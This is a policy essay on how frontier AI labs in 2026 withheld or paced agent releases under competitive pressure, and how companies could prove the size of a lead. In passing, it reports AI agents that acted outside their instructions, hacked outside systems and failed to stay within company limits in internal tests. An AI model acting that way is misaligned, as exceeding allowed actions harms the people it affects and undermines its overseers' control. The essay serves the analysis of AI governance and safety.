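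Z.ai then announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the model's weights, while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The argument for early deployment gives no reason to expect a company that is behind to wait. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before.

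The two-week delay was short, and critics pointed out that Z.ai's safeguards would be harder to enforce once anyone could download the model. But the company announced the delay and the reason for it, so American developers could see that it had chosen to hold the model back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms racing towards a disaster, a firm's willingness to stop first depends on its belief that the other might stop too. Z.ai's announcement is a small piece of evidence that at least one Chinese developer would sometimes stop.

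### OpenAI's releases and pauses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) credits it with major gains in cybersecurity, science and coding. OpenAI divided access much as Anthropic did. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and vetted defenders can apply for fuller access through the Daybreak programme.

Around the time OpenAI launched Astra, its most capable agent, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His warning was about building more powerful models, so he could consistently support selling Astra.

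OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents acted well outside their instructions, and paused training of its most capable models again in September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks for similar reasons. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let them return to their old jobs only when their teams had met certain security targets. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that both companies were slowing down but "neither is stopping".

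These pauses are examples of pacing, not of withholding agents. A company that pauses loses some of its lead in development, and a rival may not notice the pause unless the company announces it.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about deployment. The company had planned to release the model in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests. On 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said it had delayed the model because it needed more time to bring it up to the company's safety standards.

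OpenAI withheld its agents despite strong competitive pressure to release them. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google unveiled its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Any fear of falling behind should have been strongest that week. OpenAI did release another model then, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it still had a new product to compete with. As with Anthropic in April, having another product made it easier to withhold the agents.

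### Gemini 4 Argon

Google initially offered Gemini 4 Argon only to its own staff and a small group of outside testers working on cyber defence. It would admit paying subscribers once satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, said Google started with a small group to gain more confidence in the model and to put a strong defensive tool in defenders' hands as soon as possible.

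The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google opened Argon to subscribers in its Gemini app (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*) and to businesses and software developers around the world.

Two weeks of testing by outsiders may have been enough, since thousands of Google employees had used Argon before the launch. But Google had not published a test that the model had to pass before release, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Google met its condition or kept to a schedule. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that Google had always planned to start with the customers it admitted in October.

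Google also seems to have been worried about its rivals. Argon was its first flagship release since February, and before the launch Bloomberg reported that some people at Google feared it might not match competing models, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google set an introductory price of $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), a fifth of what Anthropic had charged for Fable 5 in June. Companies usually use low prices to try to win customers from established competitors. But those competitors were already selling their agents, so if Google released Argon defensively, it was reacting to existing products and didn't need to guess what its rivals had.

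### Anthropic's second delay

By the end of November Anthropic was again holding back new frontier models from general sale, until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This had delayed some launches. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January.

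*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Losing six weeks would cut a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American competitor by half and a nine-month lead over China by a sixth.

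Amodei doesn't claim to know exactly where Anthropic falls within these ranges. He accepted the delay anyway, and said he would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

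| What the company held back | Start | End | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models, from the public | February | 9 June | Safeguards that Anthropic considered good enough |
| GLM-5.3's weights | 14 August | Planned for two weeks later | Testing and stronger controls |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from most customers | 30 September | 13 October | Google's own judgement of the model |
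| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for release in October | Still delayed on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic's newest models, from the public | Autumn | Still withheld on 30 November | Better misuse classifiers |

In each row, the company named a condition that only it could judge. No company promised to wait until its lead ended or until a rival reached a certain level.

Withholding agents also makes every other company less sure of its lead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe internal debates at the two companies. Both had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If that happens, competitors will learn much less from release dates and public benchmarks. An Anthropic spokesperson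 told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since a developer's own use of an agent can cause harm.

### What governments wanted

The US government pushed AI companies both to withhold agents and to release them during the year. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded by calling Amodei a liar with "a God-complex", according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

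This dispute was about how a customer could use a model that Anthropic already sold, so Anthropic was hardly withholding all its technology from the military. But it shows how fear of a rival can influence a company indirectly. A defence ministry that worries about falling behind China may order agents for its forces, and a developer that doesn't share this worry may supply them because the ministry is a large customer. The developer's estimate of its lead would not affect the decision. Anthropic showed that a company can resist such a demand, at least for a time, though its refusal led to a public quarrel.

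In June the US government was slowing model releases. The week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before their general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government then imposed the export restrictions on Mythos and Fable. It was also working with Anthropic to give American cyber defenders and companies that run infrastructure access to Mythos 5.

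These positions are consistent if the aim was to get strong agents to American institutions early and to everyone else late. A government with that aim can speed up its own use of agents because it fears a rival, while restricting sales abroad partly to keep the same agents away from that rival.

### Telling the motives apart

A company may release an agent to earn money, to protect people from attackers, because it fears a rival or because a government wants it. The last three motives can all look like national security in a press release, and each can also bring in revenue. Knowing who gets the agent first and what the release date depends on can help distinguish these motives.

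| Motive | Who gets the agent first | What the release date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Anyone who will pay enough | When the product is ready to sell |
| Fear of a rival | Customers whom the rival might win | News of the rival's progress, or growing doubt about it |
| Defence against attackers | People who protect software and networks | When attackers are likely to have similar agents |
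| Government demand | Public bodies and their contractors | Contracts, orders and permissions |

Project Glasswing is a clear example of defensive deployment against attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to people who could repair software and withheld it from ordinary customers, who would have paid for it. The deployment was also pre-emptive, because Anthropic acted before any attacker was known to have a comparable agent. Yet it involved almost none of the danger described in the argument for early deployment, because Anthropic chose the users and kept their number small. Argon's first two weeks and the vetted access to OpenAI's models follow the same pattern.

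The desire for income and the fear of a rival are the two hardest motives to tell apart, because both lead to a general release. A developer that wants income will sell its agent whether the nearest rival is two months behind or twelve, while one that fears a rival should feel less pressure to release if it learns that its lead is twelve months. Price can also help distinguish the two motives. Google's introductory offer looks more like a fight for customers than Anthropic's decision to charge double.

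The release of Fable 5 fits the income motive, with a delay for safety work. Argon's general release could be explained by income or by Google's wish to catch up with visible competitors. None of the releases can be traced to a leader that hurried because it had become less sure of its margin. Fable 5 comes closest, because it followed AISI's result for GPT-5.5, but that result gave Anthropic definite information about a rival. If it did bring the release forward, Anthropic was reacting to news that the lead was short rather than to uncertainty about its size.

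### Whether fear of rivals is a pretext

Companies rarely cited rivals to justify their launches in 2026, which is surprising because a sceptic might say that they talk about rivals to excuse releases they want to make for money. Penn justified Fable 5 by its safeguards, and Doshi justified Argon's gradual release by the needs of defenders and by Google's wish for more confidence in the model.

Amodei cites rivals to explain why Anthropic keeps building powerful AI at all. In his November essay he rejected a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In October he argued that Anthropic can influence the rest of the industry only if it stays at the frontier. These arguments may be self-serving, and they would justify developing almost any model. They are much less useful for deciding whether to put a particular agent on sale in June or in September.

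Restraint can also be a pretext. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, TPI Media Group noted that awe at the company's technology was good for business and would make a stock market listing more attractive. In June, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University, pointed out that Anthropic had called for an industry-wide slowdown soon after confidentially filing for that listing.

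Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case about the delay announced in November. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog also found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. The company described the delay there as a risk that might slow it down relative to competitors, then a month later presented it to the public as leadership on safety.

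The prospectus helps Anthropic as much as it hurts it. A false statement to investors can bring a lawsuit, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The 15.9% rise in the share price on the day of the essay is harder to interpret. It hardly suggests that investors saw the delay as a heavy cost, but many funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them at the close.

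The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss as marketing. Reports that a model did not stay within its limits are bad publicity for a company that sells agents, and a newspaper broke the news. OpenAI also lost a planned flagship release just as two competitors were launching theirs.

These cases also show that uncertainty about rivals doesn't force a company to deploy an agent early, at least when the company thinks the agent is dangerous and has another product to sell. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without knowing what OpenAI was training, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without knowing how good Anthropic's and Google's internal models were.

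Uncertainty about the size of a lead may still shorten the delay before release. Amodei compared his six-week delay with the few months that usually separate American companies, which suggests he would have found a six-month delay much harder to accept. Companies have good reason to publicise their restraint and none to disclose that they cut a safety test short for fear of a competitor, so the known cases probably under-represent hurried releases.

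Anthropic's pause on new releases could provide better evidence. The company has said the pause will last until its misuse classifiers improve, and Google has been releasing strong agents in the meantime. If Anthropic resumes releases before the classifiers meet its own standard, and its internal records show that it did so because of Google's hidden progress, the argument for early deployment will have the kind of supporting example it has lacked so far in 2026.

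## Promises to hold back that depend on a lead, and how a lead could be proved

None of the companies that withheld agents in 2026 tied the delay to the size of its lead. Anthropic has made a promise that depends on its lead, but it covers only very powerful models. OpenAI has a rule about when it may relax its safeguards because of a competitor. Both wrote these rules before having to apply them, so the wording is a fair guide to how they meant to handle uncertainty about a rival when no launch was at stake.

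### Anthropic's promise

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic says it did so because, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026, which had reached version 3.4 by July). The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

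GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also gives a less flattering reason for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version.

Anthropic's policy now has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. The promise about a lead applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

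A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that arrives when AI research by AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress. An agent that writes most of the company's code but needs researchers to direct it could not replace them, so the promise would cover it only if the speed of progress had plausibly doubled in this way. A leader could have good reasons to withhold an agent long before it reached this level, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

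Anthropic judges its own lead. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy and decides with the chief executive whether the company's risk assessment is good enough for it to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the same dangers anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some board members. When Anthropic uses that argument and considers the industry's overall risk high, it must report what it knows about how its current and future models compare with its competitors'. It doesn't have to report this if it merely concludes that its lead is too unclear for the promise to apply.

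Outsiders get some opportunity to object. Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, at least one external reviewer must see the full risk report if the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. But the reviewer will read Anthropic's evidence about its rivals without access to the rivals' models.

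Anthropic writes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether these promises apply and will have to use its best judgment. Such doubt removes the company's obligation to wait, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

### One estimate, two burdens of proof

The policy gives no number for "soon" or for a "significant" lead. Suppose "clear evidence" means 90% confidence. Suppose also that Anthropic has built a highly capable model, and its analysts think the nearest competitor will have one between three and nine months from now, with every date in that range equally likely.

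Under the promise as Anthropic wrote it, the company must wait only if it can show that no competitor will arrive soon. A stricter promise would reverse the burden, and Anthropic would have to wait unless it could show that a competitor *will* arrive soon. The same estimate then gives these results:

| Meaning of "soon" | Anthropic has to prove its lead | Anthropic has to prove it has no lead |
|---|---|---|
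| Within 3 months | Must wait | Must wait |
| Within 6 months | May go ahead | Must wait |
| Within 9 months | May go ahead | May go ahead |

If "soon" means within six months, the chance that a competitor arrives in time is 50%, which isn't clear evidence either way. Anthropic can't prove that it has a lead or that it lacks one, so the outcome depends on which of these it has to prove. The two rules give different results for any meaning of "soon" between about 3.6 and 8.4 months, a range that includes most of the published estimates of how far China is behind.

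A better estimate might not help. If the analysts narrowed their range to between five and seven months, the chance of a competitor within six months would still be 50%, and the two rules would still give opposite answers. Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance what "soon" means and how sure it has to be.

Anthropic's promise also sets a lower standard for continuing a delay than for starting one. If the company started a delay when it was confident of a lead of nine to 12 months, and its estimate later fell to between three and nine months, it would no longer have clear evidence of a significant lead. But it would have to keep waiting if it still believed the lead was significant. A company that reached the same estimate before starting a delay would not have to start one. This is a sensible way to stop a company from abandoning a delay whenever a new benchmark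 appears. Its weakness is that only Anthropic knows what it believes, and a company under commercial pressure can sincerely change its mind about whether its lead is significant.

### OpenAI's rule

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy models with "High" capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It may lower its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

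Fortune (2025) reported that the rule drew criticism when it appeared, and it gives a careless competitor some influence over OpenAI's standards. But it is stricter than Anthropic's promise when the facts are unclear. A rumour that a Chinese laboratory has a dangerous internal model isn't rigorous confirmation, so OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards. An estimated lead of three to nine months would not change OpenAI's obligations either, because they depend on what the competitor has done.

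OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only systems that a competitor releases, but the full text also covers systems that a competitor develops. It's hard to see how OpenAI could confirm what safeguards protect a model it has never used, so in practice the rule would mostly let OpenAI react to a launch.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, and it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' deployed models already create. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without invoking the rule on competitors, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

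OpenAI's framework also covers agents only in part. It lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, as a subject for research. OpenAI must report on its safeguards against a misaligned model only if the model also has a High or Critical capability in one of the three tracked fields. An unreliable agent that spends its customers' money might not have such a capability.

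OpenAI may soon change these rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite in August, after GPT-6 Astra had neared the framework's critical threshold for hacking. New monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead, and a company with that burden might want to relax its safeguards if a competitor went without them.

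Google DeepMind gave itself the most discretion. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not tie this to the size of a lead.

### How large a lead would be enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei applies the idea of a conditional promise to a whole country. He warns that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible so that there is more time for safety.

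A model by the economist Li Gan gives a rough idea of how much a lead would allow a developer to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts half its computing power into making its models more capable gets through this period in 18 months. If it puts in only a quarter, it takes 22.1 months. The delay is fairly short because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing.

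Halving research would thus delay the leader by about four months. An equally well-equipped rival working at full speed would finish in month 27 if it were nine months behind, so the leader would still come first. If the rival were only three months behind, it would finish in month 21 and overtake the leader. A leader that estimates its lead at three to nine months therefore can't tell whether it would still finish first if it halved its research.

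Gan also calculates that a common rule for three competing companies would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69. No published estimate of the American lead is close to the extra 51 months. These figures come from a scenario that Gan adapted from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates for real companies. But they suggest that even a large lead would cover only a small part of the delay that competitors might choose together.

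Pacing uses up a lead, because a month of lost progress stays lost. A company that withholds its agents while developing new ones at full speed doesn't have this problem. If it stayed six months ahead, it could release every model six months late without a rival releasing an equivalent first. It would lose revenue and some experience with customers, which might eventually slow it down, but Amodei's limit is much less restrictive for withholding than for pacing.

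Qian objected in December that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She inferred from American policy that the target was "the larger, the better". She thinks the question of how much is enough is partly psychological, because people weigh the measured gap against other supposed Chinese advantages.

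One of these is talent. Chinese companies have recruited some well-known researchers from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Another is data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, so Chinese and American developers train largely on the same public internet.

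In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in and how long it has to last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military dominance, and why Amodei gives so little attention to manufacturing, energy and alliances.

The best reply to Qian is that benchmarks may miss the capabilities that matter most. Outsiders can test only the models they can use, and a Chinese military laboratory would have no reason to give them access to its own. A system built to analyse radar signals or plan missile strikes might also score unremarkably on a public mathematics test. A seven-month gap on a general index therefore doesn't prove that China is seven months behind in everything.

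The reply is much weaker as a reason never to slow down, because even a measured gap of two years would not rule out the same possibilities. Anyone who relies on it should say what evidence would reassure them. Evidence about chips would help in judging whether China has a secret frontier model, because Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint. A less advanced model that the Chinese military had integrated well into its weapons would be a different threat, and selling general agents to the American public would do very little to counter it.

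A leader can also work out how large a lead it needs. In the worked example, a leader with six months of safety work to do was better off waiting if the chance of a rival arriving before the work was finished was below 30%. To meet that threshold, its best estimate of its lead must be about seven months if the standard deviation is two months, and just over eight and a half if it is five. Reducing the standard deviation from five months to two would therefore help this leader as much as export controls that added a month and a half to its lead. These figures depend on made-up costs, but a government or company could substitute its own and publish the result.

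Even then, politicians might not want to give up some of the lead for safety. Kumari reports that Trump has said the United States is ahead of China and has stressed the importance of staying there. A president who wants to preserve the lead won't necessarily agree to a slowdown just because someone has proved that the lead is large enough to allow one.

### Tests, evaluators and disclosure

A leader that wants better evidence can start with independent tests of released models. These reduce measurement error and cover any foreign rival that sells access to its model or publishes the weights. Such tests were already routine by late 2026, when the British and American testing institutes had assessed several Chinese models. Common standards would make the results easier to compare. OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to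 Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. If DeepSeek and an American agency had to use the same tests, they would have less room to disagree about how far behind DeepSeek was. However, tests of released models cannot show what else a developer has built.

Independent evaluators inside companies could find that out. Anthropic committed to Amodei's proposal to admit them. Altman then announced that OpenAI would do the same, as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Evaluators would reduce concealment at the companies that admit them, but as of late 2026 the commitments came from American companies, so the evaluators would reveal nothing about a Chinese laboratory.

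A competitor would not automatically learn what the evaluators knew, either. Their purpose is to check what a company is doing, and an evaluator who told Anthropic about OpenAI's unreleased models would soon lose access to them. One solution would be to let an organisation with evaluators in both companies report only whether the gap was more or less than six months. A worried leader would then learn the fact it needed most without learning how the other company's model worked. A company that was behind would also learn how much it had to do to catch up.

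Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, accepted safety audits in September when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 75% when companies race. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the starting share, the probability would fall to 53.6%. With a common limit on capabilities research, it would fall to 4.1%. An audit that finds a competitor careful is useful, but it doesn't show that the competitor is far behind or will slow down.

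Companies can also disclose their internal models themselves. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and has promised a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. If companies usually keep their best models internal for about two months, a 30-day limit could roughly halve the time in which rivals know nothing about a new model. That should make cheating less tempting in models such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the temptation grows the longer progress stays hidden.

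But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion about the risks, and a report on risks may include little about the model's other capabilities. Anthropic can also remove trade secrets and security details from the public version. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report, which makes a false one harder to write but doesn't inform anyone outside the company. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that it uses only internally, but the company promises public results only for major deployments. Neither company's policy applies to a Chinese developer.

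Gan's model includes a much stronger form of disclosure, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No company can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. A leader that adopted full openness alone would give away the lead it was trying to measure.

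### Computing capacity and talks with China

Counting chips is the best available check on a hidden foreign programme, because a laboratory that conceals its model still needs hardware to train it. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI. If Anthropic is right, evidence about chips should give a nervous American leader some reassurance that benchmarks can't.

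An observer would still have to find all the chips, including any that Chinese companies rent abroad, and work out what they were being used for. The same hardware can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety experiments. American analysts might know the exact size of a Chinese laboratory's data centres but not whether it used a quarter or a half of them for capabilities research. In Gan's model, that difference changes the length of the takeoff by four months, which is about as long as the entire American lead by some estimates.

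Amodei wants an eventual "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War missile agreements. The New Indian Express objects that such a limit would require "a speedometer nobody has built". Amodei concedes that developers might get around limits on chips and other inputs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that after his essay appeared, over 1,300 computer scientists publicly asked Washington to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. Those tools could one day include ways to check how a data centre is being used, but in late 2026 the signatories were still asking for someone to develop them.

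In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. China is the foreign rival that matters most in the American debate, and negotiators could use the dialogue to discuss inspections or limits on chips. But the dialogue alone can't establish the size of a lead, because diplomats can't report secret projects they haven't been told about and may not want to disclose the ones they know of.

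China's response to Amodei's essay also suggested that verification would be difficult to negotiate. According to Alberto, Beijing dismissed the proposed slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The charge is understandable, because Amodei asks China to cooperate while asking the United States to restrict China's access to chips and widen the gap.

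Talks might reduce the danger even if they don't establish who is ahead. As The New Indian Express points out, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a rival that keeps racing while the leader pauses will stop if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut. An American official might therefore make Chinese counterparts more cautious by showing them exactly how OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such information with Beijing.

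### Convincing a rival

Evidence that convinces the leader it is ahead may not convince its rival. Suppose American intelligence learned from a source inside a Chinese laboratory that no Chinese company would have a comparable agent for a year. American developers could wait without losing their lead, but the government couldn't reveal how it knew. Chinese officials would see only that the Americans had released nothing, and couldn't tell whether they were being careful or had nothing to release.

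The leader could try to prove its lead by demonstrating the agent it was withholding. This might discourage the rival or frighten it into working faster, and it would show the rival what was possible. If the demonstration revealed that the two sides were almost level, some of the formal models suggest both would work faster.

To prove restraint, the leader would have to show that it wasn't secretly using the agent, for instance in its armed forces. A demonstration of the agent's abilities can't show that, but detailed records of how the company uses its models might. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. An inspector could in principle use similar logs to check where an agent had been running. A rival would need some assurance that the logs were complete, and Beijing would probably give little weight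 to an inspector whom Washington had chosen.

Anthropic has made another promise that depends on proof of this sort. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the model's risks are contained, Anthropic must at least match their overall level of safety, delaying its own models if necessary. This promise doesn't depend on the size of Anthropic's lead, but a single secretive competitor, American or Chinese, is enough to stop it from applying, because Anthropic would lack evidence about that competitor's safety.

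These differences matter if the leader learns that its margin is small. Suppose it needs six months to finish its safety work and finds out for certain that its rival will have a comparable agent in three. Anthropic's promise about a lead would probably not oblige it to wait, since a competitor would "soon" catch up. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would still apply, because the rival would not yet have developed or released anything.

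A leader that knew when its rival would release an agent would also have no reason to release its own immediately. In the worked example, each month of safety work reduced the expected accident loss by 0.5. The leader could work for almost three months and release its agent just before its rival, reducing the expected loss from 3 to about 1.5. Anthropic's recent six-week delay shows that a company may also voluntarily give up some of a small lead.

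Holding back for the full six months would be much harder. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace they would all choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. The leader would accept second place in exchange for a modest reduction in danger. It would have a better reason to hold back if it could see that its rival was also holding its agent back, or that the rival's agent was safe.
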